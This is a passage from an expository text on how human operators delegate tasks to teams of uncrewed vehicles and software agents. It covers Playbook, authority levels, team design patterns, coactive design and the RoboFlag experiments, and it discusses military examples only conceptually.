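Spelling out goals, plans and limits takes time, so teams often agree on them in advance. A play is a named task template that an operator can call with few inputs and specify further. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, gives the example of football's "Hail Mary", in which many players run far downfield and the quarterback throws a pass to one of them. The name covers countless variations in the paths the players take and how they dodge. It also excludes some actions that would serve the same purpose, such as a running play that could gain just as many yards. The captain can call the play as it stands, tell certain players where to run, or change it into a new play.

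*M:N Operations NASA/Uber Collaboration* (Shively and Sadler, 2020) shows how a play shortens the operator's work in a simulated strike. With basic tools, the operator arms a laser, marks the target with it, sends the coordinates to an armed aircraft, switches to that aircraft, arms the missile and fires. A script for the laser work reduces these six steps to four. With a play, the operator selects "Prosecute Target" and then fires. The operator decides whether to fire in all three versions. However, an operator who sends the coordinates by hand may notice that they are wrong, while one who uses the play can notice only if the display shows them.

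A single play can also direct several machines. In Shively and Sadler's example for troops in combat, one aircraft keeps watch and looks for ways out, a second observes the wider situation, and a third drops medical supplies.

Other systems use the same idea with different controls. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), the operator draws a gesture to call a tactic for a swarm, adjusts the tactic in a pop-up window, and can link several tactics into a sequence. According to *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (2016), an operator can also call a play and then redirect one robot when necessary.

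### The Playbook architecture

Miller and his colleagues built several prototypes of Playbook, a system for calling plays with uncrewed vehicles. It has five main parts:

1. The shared task model describes the tasks that the vehicles can perform, in terms that both the operator and the software use.
2. The user interface lets the operator select tasks from the model and fill in details.
3. The planner, which Miller calls the Mission Analysis Component, checks the operator's plan and completes it.
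4. The event handler adjusts the plan from moment to moment while the vehicles carry it out.
5. The control algorithms move the vehicles and operate their sensors.

Miller and colleagues illustrate the task model with a ground attack. The model divides the attack into flying in, attacking the target and flying out, with an optional task of suppressing the enemy's defences. Flying in must begin with take-off, and if the aircraft assemble as a group, they must do so before flying to the objective. If the mission includes suppression, the model offers three methods: artillery support, a decoy or an auxiliary attack. A trained pilot who hears "ground attack" already knows steps and options like these, and the model gives the software the same knowledge.

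The designer must decide how finely to divide the tasks. An operator might never want to command anything more detailed than "move to this position", but the software has to work out flap settings and fuel flow. The operator could in theory specify those too, but the plan would be useless because nobody can know that a particular setting is needed until just before the need arises. Miller and colleagues give the example of setting the flaps to 3.17 degrees at a time fixed to the hundredth of a second. In practice, fully specified plans exist only as records of missions already flown. Operators work with partial plans, which are ready to fly once they contain enough for the software to fill in the rest.

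While the operator is composing a plan, the planner keeps checking which choices are still feasible and can grey out the others. For example, if a distant target would use up most of the fuel, a long detour may no longer be available. When the operator hands over the plan, the planner breaks each unfinished task into smaller ones until the event handler can use them. It keeps everything the operator specified or reports why it can't, so the operator learns of any conflict before take-off and can still change the plan.

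The architecture diagram labels the planner's output "provably correct plans", but the proof can cover only the constraints in the model. If the model omits morning fog in a valley, the planner can send aircraft through the valley and report no problem.

### The "Airfield Denial" example

Miller's most detailed example is a prototype for planning missions by uncrewed combat aircraft. The screen shows the plan so far, the available aircraft, the aircraft already in use, and a terrain map. It initially offers three plays: Interdiction, Airfield Denial, and Suppress Enemy Air Defenses. The quickest way to plan an attack on an airfield has three steps:

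1. The operator selects Airfield Denial.
2. The operator marks a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on the map, picking each item from a menu first so that the software knows what the point means.
3. The operator presses "Finish Plan", and the planner chooses the aircraft and works out the rest.

Miller put the minimum at five selections, which matches the play and its four points.

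For a more detailed plan, the operator opens the Airfield Denial task before pressing "Finish Plan". A menu lists optional subtasks that are currently feasible, such as suppressing air defences. Flying in is compulsory, so the model includes it automatically. Selecting the flying-in subtask opens a blank template, where the operator can choose whether the aircraft fly in formation or dispersed, and set altitude limits for take-off. The operator can also specify waypoints and drag particular aircraft into the plan. At any stage, the operator can stop and leave the remaining choices to the planner.

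| Decision | Quick version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Type of mission | Operator | Operator |
| Target, home base, staging point and rendezvous point | Operator | Operator |
| Which aircraft to use | Planner | Operator |
| Whether to suppress air defences | Planner | Operator |
| Formation or dispersed flight | Planner | Operator |
| Route | Planner | Operator sets waypoints, planner fills in the rest |
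| Adjustments during the flight | Event handler | Event handler |
| Flap settings | Control algorithms | Control algorithms |

Even in the quick version, the operator chooses the target, which is probably the most important decision. Miller and colleagues often reserved this choice for a person, even when the planning software might have been able to make it. As with the elevator, a person can make most of the important decisions while doing very little of the work.

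The quick version leaves the operator less aware of what the aircraft will do. After five selections, the operator doesn't yet know whether they will suppress the air defences or go straight to the target. The interface displays the planner's choices and can show a timeline for each aircraft, and the operator can change the plan. But reading the plan takes time that the count of five selections doesn't include. An operator who approves the plan without reading it has chosen little beyond the mission and its main locations.

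The prototype also did less than the architecture allowed. It accepted plans and things to include, but not goals or things to avoid, and operators couldn't define new top-level plays. It was a tool for planning on the ground before a mission. Miller was still working on plays that would adapt to the current situation, so that an aircraft already in the air would not get an order to take off. He and his colleagues expected delegation to improve awareness, workload and performance, but had not yet tested this properly with operators. They and others later did so in experiments, some of which used a robot game called RoboFlag.

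### Levels of automation across a hierarchy of tasks

Miller and Raja Parasuraman, the lead author of the four-stage model, proposed that a level of automation is really a pattern of roles and permissions across many tasks. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, describes three ways in which a system can have more automation:

- It can handle broader tasks. An assistant who can act on "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" has more autonomy than one who needs instructions about the airline website, the car and the hotel.
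- It can act with more authority, for instance by booking the trip without asking for approval.
- It can use more resources, such as $5,000 instead of $100.

In this account, the four stages of the earlier model are only rough groups of tasks. For example, acquiring information includes pointing a sensor and choosing its settings, and the operator could delegate one without the other.

Miller also distinguishes seven degrees of authority. With "full" authority, the machine acts and need not report. With "inform", it acts and reports what it did, and with "override", it acts unless the operator steps in. With "approval", it must wait for permission. With "recommend", it can only suggest plans, and with "monitor", it can only comment on the operator's plans. With "none", the operator has not delegated the task. These degrees resemble the old ten levels, but they apply to each task separately.

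Miller's example is a play called "Overfly target", in which an aircraft flies near a target and photographs it. The operator might divide authority like this:

| Subtask | Authority | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Get an aircraft into the air | Approval | The software proposes a way to do it and waits for permission |
| Fly to the target | Full | The software picks a route and flies it without reporting |
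| Photograph the target | Recommend | The software suggests what to do, and the operator decides and chooses who does it |
| Withdraw afterwards | Inform | The software completes the task and reports |

On the old scale, the flight to the target is at about level 10 and the photography at about level 3. Averaging them would hide that the operator still controls the photography, which is the purpose of the mission.

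Different resources can have different permissions. The software might use its own company's aircraft freely but need approval to use one belonging to the battalion. The operator may also be unable to change some limits. If the rules of engagement require a person to approve every weapons release, no operator can give the software more than "approval" authority for that task.

Playbook was less flexible than this in 2005. The software could generally make any plan within the operator's constraints, and it submitted the plan for approval before or while carrying it out. If the plan was already under way, the operator's approval was closer to a veto. Shively and Sadler later described "working agreements" with three settings: the software acts and informs the operator, acts unless the operator intervenes, or offers several options.

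Delegation also offers a general argument that more automation need not reduce control. Let *S* be the set of ways in which an operator can get a task done, and let *V*(*x*) be how good the outcome of method *x* is for the operator. Adding a play without removing any existing commands gives a larger set, *S*′. Then

max *V*(*x*) over *S*′ ≥ max *V*(*x*) over *S*,

because the operator can always ignore the new play. The inequality assumes that choosing takes no time, that the operator can tell which method is best, and that he or she can still use the old methods well. An operator with twelve aircraft and little time may not meet any of these conditions.

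### The costs of delegation

Building the task model takes a lot of expert work, because someone has to specify each play's subtasks, their possible orders, the alternatives, and the details that the operator must supply. Large language models may reduce this work. *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025) presents a system that assigns tasks to mixed teams of robots. Its developers adapted it to new jobs by changing only a configuration file, and reported consistent success in text-based tests, simulations and trials with real robots. The 22 text scenarios included baggage handling, crop monitoring and mine detection. But the system responds to failures by replanning to finish the task, and the paper leaves reasoning about unrecoverable failures to future work. An operator would therefore need another way to learn that a task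 had become impossible, which Miller expects a subordinate to report.

Language models can also make it easier to give orders. In *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025), a language model translates the operator's words into structured commands, such as adding a task, updating an obstacle or changing a priority. A planner then reassigns the robots while they keep working. The operator doesn't have to learn a command language, but the model can mistranslate an order before it reaches the planner.

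Long missions with no fixed end, such as disaster response, cause further problems when a language model directs the robots. *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026) identifies three: the model's prompt keeps growing, its reasoning gets worse as robots and targets accumulate, and it stops actively monitoring an area after covering it once. In the paper's solution, the model hands some robots over to an autonomous protocol and concentrates on subtasks that need detailed parameters or careful ordering. The prompt also states how old each observation is, to keep the team monitoring. Handing robots over adds another layer of delegation, so a person supervising the whole system would also need to know which robots the model had handed over.

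Some situations will not match any play. Suppose the missing boat has sunk and its crew are drifting apart on two rafts, but every search play assumes a single object. The operator can build a search from smaller tasks, which takes time, or call the closest play and correct it. An operator who has relied on plays for months may also be out of practice at directing the aircraft in detail. These problems will not appear in a demonstration where every event has a suitable play.

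Even with a suitable play, operators must choose between speed and precision. A pilot can tell an uncrewed wingman to "reconnoiter" an area in a few seconds, but the aircraft may then take any route at any speed. If a quick order takes 10 seconds and a detailed one takes 90, twelve detailed orders take 18 minutes instead of two. Under time pressure, operators will probably give quick orders, so the detailed control the interface offers may go unused. Miller acknowledges that delegation can create more work than it saves, as it does with a poorly trained subordinate.

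Short orders also depend on shared assumptions, which Miller calls the "backplane". For example, a football captain who calls a Hail Mary doesn't have to tell the players not to shoot their opponents. Uncrewed aircraft have some built-in rules of this kind, such as returning to a set point when they lose the control signal, but Miller considers a full set very hard to encode. He says delegation is not a panacea, because explicit orders and unstated assumptions can combine in unexpected ways.

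People misread each other's intent too. Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* describes a study of four US Army battalions. Each battalion commander issued an order with a statement of intent, and four company commanders planned their own operations from it. Each company commander then received two unexpected reports. In one, something blocked the company's mission, and in the other, the company had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders judged that the responses matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases. Excluding three matches that were coincidences and three that differed substantially from what the commander had wanted leaves 11, or 34%. Some company commanders stuck rigidly to their assigned mission, and some disagreed with their superior about the meaning of a term such as "delay". Those who had worked for their commander longer did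 not appear to do better.

The sample was small, and a response that the commander did not expect may still have been reasonable. But the study weakens Miller's argument that delegation is a good model for machines because it has worked repeatedly throughout the history of warfare. The officers had a written statement of intent and a week to plan from it, but still often misjudged what their commander wanted.

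Better feedback can catch some of these mistakes. *Delegation and transparency* (Miller, 2014) argues that automation can't save operators mental effort if they have to know everything it is doing and why. It proposes using the delegated instructions to decide what the machine should communicate. Miller compares this to an anaesthesiologist supervising several subordinates, who reviews their plans at the start, gets periodic updates, and can be interrupted when something deviates significantly from the plan. Similarly, an operator with twelve aircraft could follow a few important messages instead of twelve constant streams. However, an aircraft that perfectly follows a misunderstood order has no deviation to report, and the software can detect fewer deviations when the operator specifies less.

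## Documented team patterns and what they allocate

Plays specify how machines carry out a job once somebody has ordered it, but not who notices that the job needs doing, who assigns it, or who can cancel it. Designers of different systems keep facing these questions, and some have begun to record their answers as team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of how people and machines divide work and authority.

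### What a pattern records

The idea comes from architecture. In the 1970s the architect Christopher Alexander described towns and buildings as collections of recurring problems and the solutions that tend to work. For example, people want a sunny room that doesn't overheat, and an architect can give them deep eaves, blinds, or windows that face away from the afternoon sun. Software engineers later borrowed the format. A pattern normally has five parts:

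1. A name, so that designers can refer to it.
2. The forces, meaning the pressures that pull the design in different directions.
3. The solution.
4. The consequences, both good and bad.
5. Advice on implementation.

When one person directs many machines, the main forces are the operator's workload, the competence of the whole system, and how well the operator can predict what it will do. If software plans the search strips for all twelve aircraft, the operator has less to do but is less sure where each aircraft will be in ten minutes. Planning by hand restores that certainty but increases the workload. A diagram of the finished system doesn't show why its designer chose one method over the other, so a pattern needs to describe the forces and consequences as well as the solution.

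### People, agents and tools

In *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, Shively, Brandt and colleagues use a notation that Schulte, Neerincx and Lange proposed. The notation has symbols for people, cognitive agents (software that can plan or choose between strategies) and simple automated tools. Supervisory links join a superior to a subordinate, cooperative links join partners, and a third kind carries only messages.

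Before drawing anything, the designer states the purpose of the work and the system's boundary. Inside the boundary, "workers" understand the purpose and pursue it on their own initiative, while "tools" do only what a worker has ordered. A cognitive agent can have either role. In the search, planning software is a tool if it waits for an order, but a worker cooperating with the operator if it detects a drifting aircraft and proposes a new plan unasked.

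In the original scheme, every system needs at least one human worker, only people may set the purpose, and no agent may supervise a person. These rules guarantee human authority in the diagram because they limit what designers may draw, just as the trade-off on the ten-level scale followed from its definitions. The diagram is therefore no evidence that the operator has final authority in practice.

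NASA tried the notation on a plan to fly airliners with one pilot on board, helped by a dispatcher on the ground. Shively and colleagues worked through a fuel leak:

1. A sensor detects an imbalance and alerts the pilot and the dispatcher, which requires only a message link.
2. The pilot asks the onboard software for a diagnosis, and it reports a leak in the left tank. The software now counts as an agent under the pilot's supervision.
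3. The pilot hands over fuel management. The agent opens the cross-feed and turns off the right-hand pumps, so that the aircraft uses fuel from the left tank.
4. The pilot and the dispatcher, who are partners, discuss the need to divert.
5. The dispatcher has a second agent plan the diversion.
6. The dispatcher sends the new flight plan to the pilot, who inspects and accepts it.
7. The pilot has the onboard agent arrange the diversion with air traffic control, and then orders it to carry out the plan.

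Nearly the same diagram fitted a second case, in which a thunderstorm blocked the route. In the third, a pilot approaching Washington disconnects the autopilot and turns towards the White House, less than 30 seconds away. The software warns the pilot, locks the controls and corrects the course, so an agent supervises a person, which the original scheme had ruled out. Shively and colleagues found that this reversal changed the diagram only subtly, because the notation had no explicit way to show how much authority each party held, and they concluded that it probably needed one.

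They also debated at length which pieces of software were agents and which were tools. To make these choices less arbitrary, they added ratings from existing scales. The agent that managed the fuel scored nine out of ten on Sheridan's scale because it would tell the pilot what it was doing only if necessary. The diagram still showed the pilot as its supervisor, so a supervisory link can exist even when the supervisor is told almost nothing.

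### Three patterns for sharing the operator's own work

IMPACT is a control station from which a few people direct many teams of uncrewed vehicles. Its task manager manages the operators' own duties. It detects new tasks, assigns each to a person or a program, and helps to complete it. The tool's developers documented three team patterns.

In "instructor and student", the operator and the software both look for tasks. The software starts with some programmed rules, such as one that links certain wording in a chat stream to a particular kind of task. It learns others by matching the operator's actions to the state of the command system at the time, and from the operator's corrections when it creates a task by mistake. Either party can start a task, but the operator's judgement counts as correct. Teaching takes effort, and an operator under stress may skip it, in which case the software never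 learns to recognise the tasks that could have relieved the stress. The pattern also fails if the software records too little about the situation or learns badly from it, and the developers admit that operators are then right to lose trust. The software may also copy an operator's bad habits, because it has no other standard to learn from.

"Working agreements" are rules that users set in advance about how the software may assign tasks. The developers intended the task manager to predict from past performance how well each person or program would do a job, and the agreement limits how far it can act on those predictions. Users have the authority to write the rules and reassign any task by hand, while the software makes the routine assignments. Operators have to think the rules through beforehand and remember them during the mission. The developers believe that agreements make software more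 predictable and so more trusted. But an agreement can go out of date. If it gives every check of the camera pictures to software, and fog then makes the pictures hard to interpret, the software will keep getting the checks until somebody remembers the rule and changes it.

"Ultimate override" lets the operator take complete control of a task, without negotiation and regardless of any working agreement. The developers recommend it where law or ethics makes a person responsible, or where the software's models are inadequate. The operator then has all the authority but must also take all the initiative, because the software does only what it is ordered to do. An operator with twelve aircraft can probably manage one or two of them this way. The developers worried that an override might lead people to trust the software too little. Designers can also rely on an override too much, as Boeing did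 with the 737 MAX.

These accounts of costs and benefits were mostly predictions, which the developers planned to test in later experiments.

### Tasking, teaming and swarming

Other patterns deal with orders to the vehicles themselves. Researchers who design cockpits for pilots commanding uncrewed aircraft distinguish three.

| | Tasking | Teaming | Swarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator orders | One job for one vehicle | One job for a group | A purpose for a large group of simple vehicles |
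| Who coordinates the vehicles | Mostly the operator | The vehicles' own software or a central planner | Nobody; each vehicle reacts to its neighbours |
| Search example | Aircraft 9 searches strip 4 | Four aircraft search the northern sector | Fifty small drones spread out over a bay |
| What the operator can change | Any vehicle's job | The group's job and, in some designs, each vehicle's | The swarm's overall settings |

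Tasking gives the operator the most precise control, but the number of orders grows with the number of vehicles. Teaming avoids that growth, with drawbacks that depend on the design. Two highly automated versions both weakened the pilot's awareness. In one, agents on board up to five aircraft negotiated among themselves how to divide a job. When pilots tried this kind of arrangement in a fast-jet simulator, they had trouble keeping track of the situation and controlling the aircraft, and became complacent. In the other, one pilot and four agents worked as partners, and the agents' combined behaviour was often too complex for the pilot to follow.

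The researchers therefore moved the coordination into a single planner located with the pilot. The pilot can let the planner choose the aircraft for a job, specify the aircraft, fix the job's place in that aircraft's queue, or set an exact start time. The planner works out the rest and adjusts any jobs that depend on the new one. It also has a cooperative link to the pilot, so it can warn the pilot without being asked when an order breaks a constraint. German Air Force pilots later tried this design in a simulator.

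Swarms need a different solution because their performance drops sharply when a person interferes directly with the rules their members follow. The operator gives orders to a "swarm avatar", software that translates a purpose into settings for those rules. The operator keeps authority over the swarm as a whole and some influence on the result, but has no usable way to correct one drone heading for closed airspace. A swarm is therefore a poor choice if a single stray vehicle could do serious harm, even if it makes little work for the operator.

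### Handover and indirect work

In 2019, Jurriaan van Diggelen, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, and the robotics researcher Matthew Johnson introduced a graphical language that can show how long a change of control takes and how much effort supervision requires, which a diagram of who directs whom leaves out. *Teaming up with information agents* (van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht, 2021) explains its symbols. A solid head stands for a person or machine whose work directly advances the task, and a dotted head stands for indirect work, such as a supervisor's monitoring, which takes effort but does not complete any of the task.

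Designers can also place these drawings in sequence. In a pattern called "phased autonomy", a person does the job by hand and then passes it to a machine, with a handover phase in between. After the handover, the person still keeps a small part of their attention on the machine in case they have to take over again.

Both details matter for control. Suppose the search operator needs 20 seconds to find out what an aircraft has been doing before flying it by hand. A diagram that shows a direct switch from automatic to manual omits those 20 seconds, and a designer who relies on it will overestimate how quickly the operator can intervene. The small shares of attention also add up. If each aircraft takes 5% of the operator's attention, twelve aircraft take 60%, which leaves 40% for everything else.

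Van Diggelen's group built a tool for intelligence analysts to compare such patterns. In its autonomous mode, software agents collect and process information, and the analyst can't correct their mistakes, keep them away from sensitive sources, or steer them towards a promising lead. A collaborative mode is meant to let the analyst do all three while keeping most of the autonomous mode's speed, but the group had not yet tested whether it did.

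In *Developing effective and resilient human-agent teamwork using team design patterns*, van Diggelen, Neerincx and colleagues make the broader proposal of collecting patterns in a library. They argue that a team's behaviour emerges from interactions between its members, so it is hard to design a good artificial team member in isolation.

### Five patterns for military AI

*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) applies five patterns to meaningful human control over weapons and surveillance systems. Each pattern makes a different mental demand on the person.

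| Pattern | What the person does | What the person needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time control | Steers the machine, or supervises it and steps in | Awareness of the present situation, including who could be harmed | A small reconnaissance drone |
| Distributed real-time control | Shares the control with other people | Awareness spread across the group, and good communication | The Reaper aircraft, with a pilot, a sensor operator, a mission coordinator and an analyst |
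| Prior control | Gives precise instructions and then lets go | The ability to foresee what the machine will meet | The Harpy, a weapon that circles for up to two hours looking for a specified type of radar |
| Goal-based control | Sets a goal, and the machine chooses the actions | Foresight, plus an understanding of how the machine pursues goals | Fictional microdrones that hunt people from a picture of their face |
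| Human-machine teaming | Works alongside the machine and coordinates when necessary | Justified trust in the machine as a team member | Two soldiers and two robot dogs searching a house |

The patterns combine three choices: what the person controls, when, and who does the controlling. Each choice has three options, which gives 27 combinations, and the paper presents the five most relevant to debates about military systems. It treats no pattern as best in general, but calls for a compelling reason to use one further down the table, since it will be harder to design, test and hold someone accountable for. Poor communications, a need for radio silence, very fast events or very many machines could be reasons. High risk and unpredictable surroundings count against using such a pattern.

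Prior control is the hardest of the five to reconcile with the ordinary idea of control. Suppose someone programs a drone to photograph a village along a route that avoids sacred buildings. Van Diggelen and colleagues hold that the programmer controlled the drone if the village was as expected, even though the programmer could do nothing once it had left. If the drone meets a funeral procession that nobody foresaw, the programmer may have lost control. Two people could therefore prepare equally carefully and end up with different amounts of control, depending on what was in the village. It seems clearer to say that both had authority and influence, that neither could intervene, and that the risk of being unable to intervene depends on how predictable the place is. The Harpy's two-hour limit makes sense on either view, because it restricts how far ahead the person has to predict.

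The facial-recognition drones do not meet the requirements for goal-based control. Their user would have to know how they treat bystanders, lookalikes and partly hidden faces, and van Diggelen and colleagues consider that unlikely. *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments* raises a similar doubt about pilots who transfer authority to algorithms that nobody can interpret.

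Van Diggelen and colleagues judged that meaningful control through teaming was not yet feasible because AI showed only elementary team behaviour. AI agents now often work in large groups, so this technical obstacle has probably shrunk. But better teamwork among the agents doesn't show whether soldiers would have good grounds for trusting them.

### Coactive design

Johnson is also the lead author of work on coactive design, a method that starts from the ways in which people and machines depend on each other. The method grew partly out of dissatisfaction with levels of automation. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out that almost any machine is fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. A car that can't cope with traffic is fully autonomous if its task is to follow an empty road. The levels can also misrepresent who has more power.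 If software filters the list of options and the operator has no other source, the software may exclude the best choice before the operator selects one, even though selecting looks like more authority than listing.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines a person or machine as dependent if it lacks something it needs to do an activity competently, such as knowledge, skill, energy or time. It defines interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that the parties use to manage these gaps. A dependency is "hard" if the joint work can't happen unless it is met, and "soft" if help would improve the work but isn't essential, as when one colleague mentions to another that it has started to rain.

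Meeting one dependency often creates another. A guide dog helps a blind person navigate, but the person then needs a way to control where the dog leads. Similarly, software that plans routes for twelve aircraft relieves the operator of planning, but the operator then needs to find out what it has planned and to redirect it.

Coactive design has three main requirements:

- Observability: each party can see what it needs to know about the other's state and the work.
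- Predictability: each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to rely on them.
- Directability: each can influence what the other does.

If the ninth search aircraft drifts off its strip, the map should show the drift, and the operator should know whether the aircraft will correct itself and have a command to send it back. These cover most of what the operator needs, besides time, to stay aware and intervene.

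To apply coactive design, designers list what each party does at every step and what it needs from the other. Suppose a computer lists some options, waits for the person to request a selection, and then selects one. A designer might remove the request to save time. According to the 2011 article by Johnson and colleagues, the list of dependencies shows that the person then no longer decides when the computer selects and no longer gets to see the options. A single level of automation would show only that the machine now does more. Coactive design is therefore a useful check on the claim that added automation needn't reduce control, because it identifies what the designer must put back. For example, the computer could display the options while it proceeds.

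Schraagen, Barnhoorn and van Schendel built patterns on this method for missions in which several teams of people and machines depend on one another. The patterns give team members real-time information about those dependencies. For example, if one search team can't start until another team's aircraft has refuelled, both teams would need to see the delay. Schraagen and colleagues demonstrated the patterns for several teams and considered them viable. Such a demonstration shows that designers can supply the information, but people under pressure may still not use it.

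### Teammates or tools

Johnson and Bradshaw conclude that machines should become teammates. They describe a progression from dependence through independence to interdependence. For example, engineers first had to make uncrewed aircraft fly stably by themselves, then had to decide how much to let them do unsupervised, and now want several of them to work well with their operators. They think a machine that is completely capable alone but can't work with others would fit badly into most jobs, just as such a person would. A good teammate mentions that it is running late or warns of a hazard without being asked. Johnson and Bradshaw observe that this soft support separates great teams from good ones.

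Lyons and colleagues also argue from psychology that close cooperation draws on social habits people evolved through foraging and fighting in groups, and that a machine that engages those habits can work more fluidly with a person. They treat social engagement as separate from autonomy, since Paro, a robotic baby seal, gets strong social responses with almost no autonomy. They also cite an experiment in which people complied twice as often with a planner's proposals to reroute an uncrewed aircraft when they could see the reasons. Higher compliance is a gain only if the proposals were good, because an operator who complies with a bad route has less influence on the outcome.

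Responsibility is a good reason to side with Shneiderman, who wants machines to be tools rather than teammates. Teammates have obligations to each other, and a person can be held accountable for failing to meet them, but a search aircraft can't. Van Diggelen and colleagues, who support teaming, warn in their paper on military AI that responsibility becomes harder to assign as the number and variety of controlling parties grow, and that indirect control can let people evade it.

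Much of what Johnson and Bradshaw want from a teammate would also suit a tool. An elevator's floor display reports progress, and a fuel gauge with a warning light gives unrequested help. The tool and teammate views differ mainly over initiative, meaning whether a machine should start work, object to an order or change a plan without being asked. An aircraft that leaves its strip to help a neighbour may be an excellent teammate, but the operator has to notice the gap it left. On initiative, the tool view is safer for the operator's control, while the teammate view is more useful when communications fail or events move too fast for orders. Neither term fits NASA's software that locks out a pilot, because it briefly has authority over the pilot.

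### How researchers have evaluated patterns

One common method is to walk a pattern through cases, as NASA did with the fuel leak. *Developing team design patterns for hybrid intelligence systems* reports patterns drawn from four applications and describes them as generalisable across domains. TU Delft's *Design Patterns* lists further sets, including some for allocating moral decisions between people and machines. One case that doesn't fit is enough to prove a pattern incomplete, but a walkthrough can't prove that people will do their part. For example, the pilot inspects the new flight plan in NASA's sixth step, but the diagram would be the same if a tired pilot accepted the plan unread.

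Johnson and colleagues illustrated coactive design with their results from the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams from eight countries tested working systems on three simulated disaster tasks. They regard the challenge as an excellent evaluation of different approaches to designing human-machine systems, but the entries also differed in their programmers, operators and control software, so a team's score can't isolate the effect of its design method.

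*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) used expert judgement to evaluate three patterns for a naval operator supervising a fleet of uncrewed boats. The first two each keep one level of automation throughout. In "task delegation", software proposes tasks and the operator selects one. In "goal delegation", software generates tasks to meet the operator's goals and carries out the best one, and the operator can step in only after it has started. Two experts in naval operations tried an interface for each of these patterns in a scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither pattern was clearly better, and each had strengths in different situations.

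The researchers then combined them into a mixed pattern:

| Stage | What the software does | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Gathers, filters and prioritises detections | Open the detailed data |
| Orient | Labels the situation and explains why | Check an unfiltered view and correct the interpretation |
| Decide | Ranks possible actions and gives reasons | Overrule the ranking or create another action |
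| Act | Carries out routine manoeuvres by itself | Approve critical or escalating actions first |

Two other experts evaluated this version. Van Tuijn and colleagues conclude that the right level depends on the context and the stage of the decision, and that mixed patterns best fit operational, regulatory and technological conditions. This is plausible and agrees with the earlier argument for giving each function its own level. But only four people took part, and the two pairs saw different designs, so nobody directly compared the mixed pattern with both alternatives. The researchers acknowledge that its claimed advantages, such as lower workload and retained awareness, still need a full evaluation.

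Experienced officers can tell whether a division of work fits the regulations and how a navy operates, and they may spot a missing command that an engineer would overlook. They are less able to predict how fast they would catch a rare fault after three quiet hours. Their approval of an interface also does not show that a crew using it would find more vessels or make fewer mistakes.

For critical actions, the proposed naval interface waits for the operator's approval "or the expiry of a visible time-to-veto interval", so the action goes ahead if the operator doesn't answer in time. Suppose the interval is 30 seconds, four boats request approval at once, and each request takes 12 seconds to judge. The operator judges two requests, is halfway through the third when the interval ends, and hasn't opened the fourth. Two boats then carry out critical actions that nobody has approved.

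## Experiments with one operator and several vehicles

Calculations like these predict that operators will run out of time, but it takes an experiment to show when that happens and what they lose as a result. Researchers have usually tested delegation by giving one person four to twelve simulated vehicles and varying how that person gives orders. An early series of these tests used a computer game.

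### RoboFlag

RoboFlag is a version of capture the flag in which one person directs a team of simulated robots against an opposing team of the same size. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision of multiple robots* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments that used RoboFlag to test a simple form of Playbook. Operators could steer a robot manually by setting waypoints, or they could call a play such as patrolling the border.

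In the first experiment, the opponents were unpredictably offensive or defensive. Operators with the delegation interface succeeded more often and finished sooner.

The second experiment tested the value of having both plays and manual control. Operators performed best when they could switch freely between the two, although they reported a slightly higher workload. This is fairly direct evidence that automation and human control can increase together. The combined interface adds automation to manual control without removing any of the operator's commands, and it lets the operator decide more than plays alone do, with the same automation.

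Adding manual control improved results over plays alone. The plays were equally good in both conditions, so the improvement probably came from what operators did with their extra commands. For example, a robot ordered to patrol the border will keep patrolling after the opponents have gone elsewhere, but an operator who notices can send it somewhere more useful.

The third experiment varied two kinds of flexibility. One was how much a single order covered: a waypoint, a play, or a "superplay" that combined several plays for a group. The other was how many robots received the order. Furukawa, in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*, describes the eight interfaces:

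| Robots that receive each order | Waypoints only | Plays only | Superplays only | Free choice of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Tested | Tested | | |
| The whole team | Tested | | Tested | |
| As many as the operator selects | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |

Operators controlling four robots performed better on the four flexible interfaces (bottom row) than on the restricted ones, but this advantage disappeared with eight robots.

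Operators also reported more workload with eight robots than with four, and more when they had only waypoints than when they had some kind of play, so plays did save effort. The researchers suspected that choosing among many kinds of order added back some of that effort, and that operators with eight robots had no time to spare for choosing.

Another explanation, at least as plausible, is the number of opponents. The two teams were always equal in size, so an operator with eight robots also faced eight opponents. That gave the operator more to watch and probably made the game change faster, which would make any interface that depends on careful choices less effective. Eight robots mapping an empty building might have given a different result. The experiment shows that flexibility stopped helping when the job got harder, but it can't separate the effect of more robots from the effect of more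 opponents.

Furukawa, who had worked on the experiment, tested the workload explanation by simulating the operator. The model broke the job into recognising the situation, deciding and acting, and gave each step a time and a mental load. It rested on two main assumptions. The first was that choosing takes longer when there are more options. The second was that operators have to correct their robots by hand more often when they have eight. On the interfaces where operators selected the number of robots, for example, the assumed chance of a correction was:

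| | Four robots | Eight robots |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 20% | 40% |
| Plays | 10% | 20% |
| Superplays | 5% | 10% |

Furukawa ran the model 1,000 times for each interface and team size, and each run covered 60 seconds of play. The interface that allowed free choice of everything produced a high workload, especially with eight robots, and the pattern was close to what the human operators had reported.

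This supports the explanation less than it seems to. Both assumptions raise the predicted workload in the very case the model was meant to explain. The first version also predicted too little workload for the interfaces that commanded the whole team at once, and it fitted better only after Furukawa raised the chance of a correction for those interfaces. The model shows that the effort of choosing could account for the result, but it doesn't rule out the opponents as the cause.

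### Fan-out

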